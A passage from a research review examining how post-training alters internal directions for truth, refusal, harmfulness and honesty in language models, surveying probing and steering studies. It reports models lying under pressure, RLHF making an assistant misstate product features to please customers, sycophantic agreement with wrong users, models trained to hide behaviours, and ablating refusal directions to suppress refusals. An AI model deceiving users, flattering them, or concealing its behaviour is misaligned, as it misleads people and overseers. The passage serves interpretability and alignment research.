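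These figures make the maps look somewhat more alike than they are. Before comparing two maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides changes at the weaker sites. Even so, individual points sometimes differed by half the full scale.

Post-training can also change the form in which a fact is represented without changing its location. Du and colleagues tested for this by copying activations between the base model and its post-trained versions. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but the reverse often failed. The post-trained models can evidently still use the old form, but post-training has added something that the base model's layers can't use.

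### The truth of statements

To find the truth direction in Llama, the researchers took activations at layer 12, at the last token of each statement. They computed the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table compares the instruct model's own direction with the base model's, both applied to the instruct model's activations. The steering columns give the intervention effect, where 1 means a complete reversal.

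| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
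| Chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction was the better probe on three of the six sets. This can happen because difference in means does not choose the direction that minimizes errors. Steering worked about equally well with either direction. When the prompt contained "The city of Paris is in France", the instruct model answered TRUE with near certainty, and steering with the base model's direction made it answer FALSE with equal certainty. In Mistral, the two directions' steering effects never differed by more than 0.02.

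The truth direction therefore passes both classification and steering tests. But the representation may still have changed along that direction. On the statements about cities, the base model's probe was 81% accurate on the base model's activations and 96% accurate on the instruct model's. True and false statements may have moved further apart, or both groups may have shifted relative to the cut-off, which Du and colleagues' formula for the probe fixes at zero. They reported accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't tell which.

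The statements were also short and uncontroversial, and the prompts gave the model no reason to answer falsely. A preserved truth direction does not show whether an assistant is honest, that is, whether it says what it represents as true.

### Confidence

Post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with their base models. Du and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons could explain the difference. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and it adds a fixed vector of output weights to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. Entropy neurons have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. They make the model's whole distribution of probabilities sharper or flatter, much as a temperature setting does. To find them, the researchers calculated

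$$\text{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{W_U\,w}{\|W_U\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

where w is the neuron's output weights, W_U is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token, and its norm is taken separately for each token. A low value means that the neuron pushes all tokens' scores by similar amounts. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, they chose the ten with the lowest values.

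Across five comparisons in three model families, a base model and its successor shared eight to ten of their ten entropy neurons. Du and colleagues concluded that these neurons don't account for the change in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because they compared only weights. Their test would miss a shared neuron that made the successor's answers more confident by firing more strongly, which it could do. The cause of the change in confidence therefore remains unknown.

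### The direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction largely controls whether a model refuses, in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Du and colleagues looked for this direction in the three versions of Llama by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then added each direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests and counted how many answers began with a refusal.

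| Model | No steering | Its own direction | SFT model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | not reported | 59% (its own) |
| SFT | 1% | 100% | 100% (its own) | 85% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

The base direction made the base model refuse more than half of the harmless requests but had little effect on the instruct model. Removing the base direction from the instruct model's activations only reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 95%. The instruct model's refusals depended almost entirely on its own direction.

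The SFT model does not fit this pattern. The base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, a higher share than in the base model, even though the base and SFT directions had a low cosine similarity. The cosine was therefore a poor guide to the base direction's effect in this model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT left the model easy to push into refusing, and that DPO later reduced this tendency in the instruct model. That is possible, but the SFT and instruct models had different training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the data. The SFT model's refusals also depended less on a single direction, since it still refused 79% of harmful requests without its own direction. It may have several internal routes to a refusal, and the base direction may activate one of them.

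Results from other model families are also mixed. In the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B, the model's own direction produced refusals on 75% of harmless requests, compared with 9% for the base model's direction. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, the figures were 68% and 27%. But removing the base direction reduced Qwen's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, almost as much as removing the instruct model's own direction, which reduced them to 4%. Du and colleagues count Qwen as another case in which transfer failed, though the removal results look more like a partial success.

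The researchers also measured the truth and refusal directions differently. For truth, they gave every model the same bare statements and read the same token. For refusal, they gave each model its own chat format and chose whichever token worked best, which was the fourth from last in the Llama base model, the second from last in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. These choices could explain some of the difference between the models' refusal directions.

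Gemma provides a cleaner test because the researchers used the same layer and the last token in both versions, with nearly the same format. The base direction failed to transfer there too. The vector's length can't explain the failure. A short base direction would have less effect when added to the activations, but its length makes no difference when researchers remove it. Gemma's instruct version still refused 87% of harmful requests after they removed it.

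Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, avoided the problem of mismatched training by making their own assistants from the base models of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They taught each model to refuse in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no frozen reference model. The harmful prompts all came from the same collection, though the ORPO training set was smaller.

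In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from the reasoning version. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. Sampling noise explains little of this, because agreement between directions from resampled prompts was mostly above 0.9, though it fell to 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers of Qwen. The study had no control directions for unrelated concepts, so part of the movement may be the kind of general turn that Tsatsos measured. Still, the results make it unlikely that post-training leads every model to the same refusal direction.

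### Why might truth survive when refusal changes?

A model may already need to keep track of truth to predict text, whereas refusing is something an assistant does. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how predicting text could teach a model to track truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much more slowly, it also learned to separate true from false statements along a line, which improved its predictions. Experiments with pretrained language models supported this account.

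A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose half of all passages contain only true statements and half contain only false ones, and each statement has one right ending and nine equally likely wrong ones. A model that ignores truth can do no better than give the right ending a probability of 1/2 and each wrong ending 1/18. We can measure its average error by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual ending:

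$$\tfrac12\log_2 2+\tfrac12\log_2 18\approx 2.58\text{ bits}$$

Now suppose the model can tell from an earlier statement which kind of passage it is reading. It predicts the ending with certainty in true passages and gives each wrong ending 1/9 in false ones, so its average error is

$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\log_2 9\approx 1.58\text{ bits}$$

Tracking truth therefore saves one bit on every later statement. Real text is much less regular, but an unreliable web page tends to contain more than one error. An assistant also needs to distinguish true statements from false ones to answer questions correctly, so post-training is unlikely to remove this distinction.

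Base models also refuse harmful requests, so the second part of the explanation, that refusing belongs to the assistant, needs some correction. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, and both refused only 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusals in the base model. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

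This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that Gemma's refusal direction changed, because the two studies tested transfer in opposite ways. The chat model's direction works on the base model, but the base model's direction has little effect on the chat model. Both results make sense if the base model already has layers that can turn a certain pattern into a refusal, but harmful requests activate that pattern only weakly before post-training. A direction computed from the base model's activations would then contain little of that pattern.

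The Qwen and Gemma base models may have learned to refuse from other assistants, since they trained on data from after the release of ChatGPT, which may include its refusals. Developers also filter such data and sometimes add machine-written examples. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data dates from before November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and steering with its own direction often made it claim that it didn't understand or couldn't help. They found no single direction that controlled its refusals. Chat training seems to have added a different mechanism in this model, although LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the other models, which could explain some of the difference.

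The prompt's format also matters a great deal. Pythia-12B, an older open model, had a refusal rate of 13% in a test reported in the discussion below the post. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, the rate rose to 100%, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. A base model can apparently predict that such a character would refuse. This fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which pretraining teaches the model that assistants sometimes refuse, while post-training makes the assistant its usual character and changes how a harmful request leads to a refusal.

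### Harmfulness and refusal

A model might recognise a request as harmful and still comply, so researchers need to separate harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the special tokens that close the user's turn.

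When a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations at the end of the request therefore seem mainly to represent harmfulness, and those at the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse.

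Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering with the refusal direction usually left it at "No", even though the same direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. This is good evidence that the directions differ, but "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction could favour that word regardless of what the model represents about harm. When a reader asked what would happen without the fixed choice of answers, Zhao and colleagues replied that the results were mixed and the model sometimes declined to answer.

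In one study, fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had very little effect on its representation of harmfulness. Training can evidently change refusals a great deal while leaving the model's ability to recognise harm mostly intact. The experiments covered only instruct models, so they don't show that the harmfulness direction came from pretraining. The separation between harmfulness and refusal may not be permanent. *HARC* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that deliberately links the two directions to make refusals more robust.

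If harmfulness and refusal are separate, Du and colleagues' refusal direction probably mixes them, because it comes from contrasting harmful with harmless requests. Suppose u_H and u_R are perpendicular directions of length 1, for harmfulness and refusal. A harmful request adds a to the activation along u_H, and any request that the model refuses adds b along u_R. The measured direction is then

$$v=a\,u_H+b\,(p_{\text{harmful}}-p_{\text{harmless}})\,u_R$$

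where each p is the share of requests that the model refuses. The Llama base model refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, a difference of 0.20. For the instruct model the difference was 0.98. The instruct model's direction would therefore contain 4.9 times as much of the refusal component, even if training had left both underlying directions exactly where they were.

This could lower the cosine between the two measured directions, but only so far. Whatever the values of a and b, it could not fall below

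$$\cos\theta_{\min}=\frac{2\sqrt{4.9}}{1+4.9}\approx 0.75$$

Under these assumptions, the very low cosines that Du and colleagues found need a further explanation. Training may really have changed the refusal direction, as Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest. The choice of tokens may also have lowered the cosines. For the Llama base model, Du and colleagues used a short format and took the fourth token from the end. This token is probably at or near the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is represented. For the instruct model, they used the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is represented. The low cosine in Llama may therefore come partly from comparing harmfulness with refusal.

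### Harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fitted probes to 360 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model. The probes covered truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness to typing errors. Their accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, which suggests that the model learned these distinctions long before any alignment training.

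High probe scores can appear even earlier than that, before the model has learned the concept being probed. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through 39 checkpoints, from its random starting parameters to the finished instruct model. They computed one direction for harm in general and one for each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, by contrasting harmful prompts with ordinary instructions at layer 15. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the first checkpoints, including near the random start, when the model had learned nothing about harm.

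This is possible because even a random network gives every word its own pattern of numbers, which a probe can use to detect words that are common in the harmful prompts. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, early scores for some kinds of harm dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so the rewriting had not removed every clue. They then used harmless test prompts that kept the sentence structure of harmful ones. The random network scored between 0.5 and 0.7 on this test, and scores rose during pretraining roughly as expected if the model were learning the concept.

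Even random labels could produce high scores. The researchers shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and computed a new direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, but individual runs varied widely at the later checkpoints. By then the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were so far apart that a slight imbalance in the shuffled labels could point the direction along the real difference or against it.

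The harm directions changed in phases. Directions from the same period (early pretraining, late pretraining or post-training) were more similar to one another than to directions from other periods. The largest single shift came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and it persisted through DPO and the final stage. All seven kinds of harm shifted together. Throughout training, the average activation on harmless prompts also tended to move at the same points as the average on harmful prompts. This looks more like a general change in the model's activations than a new concept of harm. Some of the change was specific to certain harms, as privacy violations and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm at the SFT stage.

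Harmfulness directions still transferred between checkpoints despite the large shift. Directions from about step 80,000 of pretraining onwards gave high AUROC at all later checkpoints, including the assistant, and the assistant's directions worked on checkpoints back to about that step. This test used the original prompts, so word cues probably raised the scores. The result still agrees with Tsatsos's finding that probes for harmful requests lose little accuracy when the direction turns.

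In the same model, AUROC for truth on statements about cities started much lower than for harmfulness and rose during pretraining. This fits Ravfogel and colleagues' account, in which a model learns facts before it learns to separate true from false. But Maruyama and Pace think the contrast with harmfulness probably comes from the datasets. True and false statements about cities use almost the same words, so they are much harder to separate in a random network.

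Steering showed a clearer difference between the base model and the assistant. The instruct model normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Steering it with harmfulness directions from late pretraining changed this rate modestly, while directions from the SFT checkpoint onwards could raise it sharply even at low strength. This pattern would appear if the directions combined harmfulness with refusal, because the later models refuse more of the harmful prompts, so their directions would contain more of the refusal component. Steering away from harmfulness lowered the refusal rate only slightly, so the instruct model's refusals must also depend on something other than this direction.

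## Does training for honesty change what the model represents, or only what it says?

An assistant can keep its base model's truth direction and still mislead people, because what a model says can differ from what it represents as true. A model is accurate if its representations match the facts, and honest if its statements match its representations.

Suppose a model says that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, the correct figure, whenever someone asks neutrally. A user then tells it to act as a government press officer and announce that the rate was below 5%, and the model writes a confident paragraph saying so. The paragraph contradicts the figure that the model represents and can still produce. A model that had learned the wrong figure and repeated it would be inaccurate but honest.

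Training for honesty could change what a model represents, or it could bring the model's statements closer to what it already represents. The evidence on representations comes from open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The evidence here on frontier models covers only their behaviour.

### Separating honesty from knowledge

Most benchmarks of truthfulness reward knowledge, so a model that knows more can appear more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a claim with a known answer and a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false. The researchers also ask the model about the claim neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the claim has a yes-or-no answer. They treat the neutral answers as the model's belief only if those answers agree. Otherwise,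 they treat the model as having no belief to contradict, so the example can't count as a lie.

The study tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. No leading model in the main comparison was honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. In many of the remaining cases, the models evaded the question. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Newer models may score differently, but these results show that knowledge can improve without honesty improving.

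MASK's labels for lying agreed fairly well with the models' own accounts. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterward, without the pressure to lie, whether it had lied, its answer matched the label 83.6% of the time. But MASK compares only outputs, so it can show that a model gives the right answer under neutral conditions, but not whether the activations still represent that answer while the model writes the false one.

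### Rewarding satisfied users

Preference training that rewards the wrong thing can widen the gap between what a model believes and what it says. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. The paper studies versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

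The main test was a simulated shop. The customer wanted a particular feature but could see only the products' prices, while the assistant had more information about them. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions, in which the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or did not mention the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

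| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused or merely indifferent, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its beliefs. They asked a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability of the answer "true" as the belief p. Their Bullshit Index is then

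$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs in statements that the model claims are true and false, σ_p is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly (or invert them perfectly, as a consistent liar would), and 1 means that the two are unrelated.

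Suppose a model gives half of the statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and claims that exactly the first half are true. Then r is 1 and the index is 0. Now suppose training makes it also assert 60% of the statements it thinks unlikely. It now claims that 80% of all statements are true, with an average belief of 0.6 in those and 0.1 in the rest, so

$$r=\frac{0.6-0.1}{0.4}\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}=0.5$$

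The index has risen to 0.5 although no belief has changed. In the experiment, RLHF raised it by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

This is good evidence about a reward that conflicts with honesty, but ordinary alignment training also rewards honest answers. The researchers counted four kinds of misleading language, including true statements chosen to give a false impression. These became 27 to 58% more frequent in the shop, but only about 8 to 10% more frequent in 2,400 broader scenarios. The researchers inferred the model's beliefs from its answer probabilities, so they could not test whether its activations had changed.

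*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examined activations after RLVR. Some of its models gave the same verdict on every input, yet a probe fitted before the training and left unchanged could still recover the correct verdict from their activations. The paper also describes an experiment in which SFT damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know". Probes from the base model could still distinguish the questions the fine-tuned model could answer from those it couldn't.

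### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user against the evidence. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a user's endorsement of a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and the least sycophantic agreed 46.6% of the time. Random guessing would have produced agreement 25% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

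The seven models include Pythia and OPT, which had no alignment training, so sycophancy doesn't require alignment training. These older models may also have had little knowledge for the user to override. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses a stricter test that counts only cases where a model answers correctly and then changes its answer after the user disagrees.

To see when the user's opinion took effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. This technique feeds the activation from a middle layer into the model's final output step, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Without an opinion in the prompt, the model developed a preference for the correct answer between about layers 16 and 19. When the prompt included an opinion, that preference never became strong, and the model favored the user's answer from about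 layer 19. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion keeps the model from forming a preference based on its knowledge.

The logit lens measures only which output the activations favour, so the activations could still represent the correct answer along a direction that has little effect on the output. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) supports this possibility. In 12 open models from five developers, the same small set of attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) was involved in sycophancy, false statements about facts and lying on instruction. Meta's further post-training of Llama-3.1-70B into Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophantic behaviour about tenfold, but the shared mechanism remained, and interventions on it had a larger effect than before. DPO aimed directly at sycophancy also left the relevant probes unchanged. The paper concludes that these models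 detect the user's mistake internally but still produce agreement.

Other results suggest that post-training does reorganise how models represent truthfulness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on other kinds of true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The directions for sycophantic lying and for other falsehoods were also less similar in the chat models. This agrees with earlier work, summarised in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which found that models represent sycophancy and truthfulness along independent directions.

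These findings are compatible, since one paper mostly studied further training of finished assistants and the other compared base models with chat models. The same attention heads can also contribute to two behaviours that have different directions in the residual stream. In practice, a probe for false statements may miss a chat model's sycophantic lies even if the model represents the user as wrong.

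The blog post *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic using SFT, then tried three ways to reverse this. Two used answers that a larger model had revised according to written principles, either as examples to imitate or as the preferred answers in DPO. The third used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Probes read the last token of each prompt and predicted whether the model's answer would be sycophantic.

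| Version of Qwen3-8B | Sycophancy score | Own probe, best layer (AUROC) | Sycophantic model's probe, average layer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not reported | 0.789 | 0.661 |
| Made sycophantic | 0.447 | 0.853 | not applicable |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.348 | 0.845 | 0.738 |
| GRPO | 0.169 | 0.731 | 0.651 |
| DPO on revised answers | 0.166 | 0.877 | 0.701 |

GRPO and DPO produced almost the same behaviour but very different activations. Probes distinguished sycophantic from honest answers slightly better after DPO than in the model trained to be sycophantic, but worse after GRPO than in the original model. The distinction also depended more on one direction after DPO. Removing the best direction and fitting a new probe reduced the DPO model's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.713, while the other models kept at least 92% of their original score.

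The numbers come from one model and 500 prompts. Each version's probe was trained on that version's own answers, so the proportion of sycophantic examples differed between probes. The paper also does not test whether the model uses the direction.

### One honesty direction, before and after fine-tuning

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) provides the most direct test of whether an honesty direction survives further training. The researchers extracted this direction from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 50 scenarios in which the model had supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. Two versions of the instructions differed only in their ending, which told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations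 over each answer and fitted a logistic regression to separate honest from dishonest answers. Its weights, scaled to length 1, gave the direction v̂.

Their steering methods change only the tokens that fall on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary m. One method moves them to a fixed target s:

$$h\leftarrow h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v\quad\text{if }\rho<m,\qquad\rho=h\cdot\hat v$$

The other reflects tokens across the boundary, so those far on the dishonest side move a long way and those near the boundary hardly move. The researchers then used the same direction in four settings.

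| Setting | Measure | No steering | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, a game of deception | Games won against the steered impostors | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench, models trained to hide a behaviour | Hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| MASK, after harmful fine-tuning | Honest answers | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

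In the last setting, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on risky financial data, which can cause emergent misalignment, or misbehaviour well outside the subject of the training. This reduced its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the original model's direction then raised the score well above where it had started. The direction used for the AuditBench models also came from an earlier version, before further fine-tuning.

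These results show that steering along the old direction still makes the later layers of the fine-tuned models produce more honest answers. They also suggest that the original assistant could have answered more honestly, since steering adds no knowledge about the questions.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not rotate the honesty direction. They infer this from the success of steering, without measuring the angle between the original direction and one extracted from the fine-tuned model. But if the direction had rotated moderately, most of a push along the old direction would still point along the new one, which could easily be enough for steering to work. The pushes were also very strong. For the fixed-target method on MASK, the target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest answers. The effect of such a strong push is weak evidence of how the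 model uses the direction in ordinary text.

Steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which complicates the comparison. The fixed-target method reduced it from 82.2% to 65.8%, so the impostors in Among Us may have lost partly because they played worse. Reflection reduced it only to 78.9%, which makes the 80% win rate of the impostors' opponents under that method easier to interpret. Steering also left much of the emergent misalignment in place. The rate of misaligned answers had risen from 0 to 40.7%, and steering reduced it to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

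The choice of examples seems to matter a lot. AuditBench's original honesty-steering tool found only 35 to 39% of the hidden behaviours, slightly fewer than an investigator found without steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute their better result partly to their new examples, which contrast disclosing a mistake with deflecting a question about it. The resulting direction may therefore represent frankness more than truth. Their study also began with a finished assistant, so it doesn't show whether alignment training created the direction or the base model already had it.

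### Training on wrong answers

Zolfaghari (2026, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, with AUROC above 0.9997. Probes on the models before fine-tuning, which could only use differences between the correct and incorrect text, reached 0.72 to 0.84.

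The controls suggest that this is not a direction for dishonesty. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains small additions to a model's parameters, and these leave a recognisable mark on the activations whatever the data contain. This mark's direction overlapped little with the supposed honesty direction, with an average cosine below 0.05, so it is probably not the whole explanation. But when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, AUROC for the honesty direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which is close to chance.

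The causal evidence is weak. Zolfaghari steered the models that had learned correct answers and measured how often they answered incorrectly, using 60 questions per condition. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards dishonesty raised the error rate from 53% to 80%, but steering equally strongly in the opposite direction raised it to 78%. In the other models, the effects were small compared with the sampling error, and no model's error rate changed steadily as the steering got stronger. Many of the steered answers that Zolfaghari inspected were repeated fragments, which the automatic scoring could not judge properly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the steering direction affects answers. As Zolfaghari points out, it also doesn't test whether a model trained on wrong answers still represents the right ones.

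*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models to assert false facts, then used a truth probe to compare the score of each original fact with that of its false replacement. All the models asserted the falsehoods, but the margin by which the truth still outscored them varied from fact to fact. When this margin was larger, the model also misbehaved more on unrelated questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two question sets. Training a model to say something false can therefore leave very different amounts of the original belief in place, and the model's answers about the fact don't show how much.

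### Testing consistency without labels

The probes discussed so far need examples that someone has labelled true or false, honest or dishonest. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) avoids this by relying on logic. It adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(p_i^{+}-(1-p_i^{-})\right)^2+\min\left(p_i^{+},p_i^{-}\right)^2\right]$$

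The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs, adding 0.25 in that case.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended the method to pairs of opposed statements. One pair contrasts "Women are effective leaders in many fields" with "Women are too emotional to lead". If p̄ stands for the probe's scores on the harmful statement, their Contradiction Index is

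$$\mathrm{CI}=p^{+}\bar p^{+}+p^{-}\bar p^{-}$$

If the probe gives the two "Yes" versions 0.92 and 0.14, and the "No" versions 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If it accepts both statements, giving their "Yes" versions 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77. A second measure, Polar Consistency, checks whether the probe accepts the safe statement about as strongly as it rejects the harmful one.

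The researchers tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average, while constructing the pairs differently changed it by only 0.07, so the scores depended on more than the sentence's form. Instruction-tuned models separated the statements more accurately and contradicted themselves less than base models. That suggests a change in representation, although the tuned group included Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify harmful content.

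A low Contradiction Index does not guarantee a coherent belief. In an illustration by Sadiekh and colleagues, a probe that doesn't clearly separate the two statements scores 0.13, lower than the 0.17 for one that separates them well. CCS also doesn't identify which property the probe detects. For these pairs it could be truth, harmlessness or social acceptability, and instruction tuning might well make the model represent the last two more distinctly. So the method tests whether a model is consistent about harmful claims, but not whether its output matches what it represents as true.

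### Changed expression or limited probes?

The evidence suggests that honesty training mostly changes what models say about plain facts, not how they represent them. Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the MASK honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B. Training the same models' activations to resemble those under honest prompts raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. The instruction worked about as well as the training even though it contained none of the relevant facts, so the models must already have had much of what they needed to answer honestly.

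But the stability of truth probes would be much less informative if the probes measured something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that they may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. True statements are often more likely than false ones, and there is no reason to expect honesty training to remove a model's representation of what is likely. A probe could therefore work equally well before and after training without measuring what the model believes. The correlations in *Knowingly Wrong* suggest that its probe measured something relevant to behaviour, but the probe's margins might also be larger for more familiar facts.

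Truth probes are also limited because they estimate whether a statement is true, while an honest answer depends on what the model is about to do with that information. Training could change how a model represents a lie it is about to tell without affecting a truth probe. The falling scores on sycophantic lies and the sharper distinction after DPO both suggest that this happens. *Honesty Is a Race* describes a consistent result. After RLVR, a new probe could still distinguish cheating from honest code on the trained task, but probes for deception in general did much worse.

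Training can also change which other concepts influence a judgment of truth. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studied how models check claims posted by people with different jobs. In the deep layers of the base model, the direction for the poster's social status pointed partly away from "false" (cosine −0.24). This relation disappeared after SFT, although probes could read the poster's job equally well at every stage.

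It is therefore plausible that training changes only what a model says about facts and not how it represents them, but this account is too simple for honesty. The evidence is also limited because few of these experiments trained honesty itself. Most rewarded customer satisfaction or correct results, or deliberately taught models to say false things. The clearest exceptions trained open models to be less sycophantic, and none of the studies followed a frontier developer's honesty training from the base model to the finished assistant.

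## What does training do to emotion concepts and to the model's character?

The main evidence on how training affects emotion concepts is about how active they are, not which directions represent them. Most of it comes from an Anthropic study that compared 171 emotion concepts before and after post-training in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. Studies of open models with up to 70 billion parameters test some of that study's assumptions and look at the assistant's character more broadly.

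### Making emotion vectors from stories

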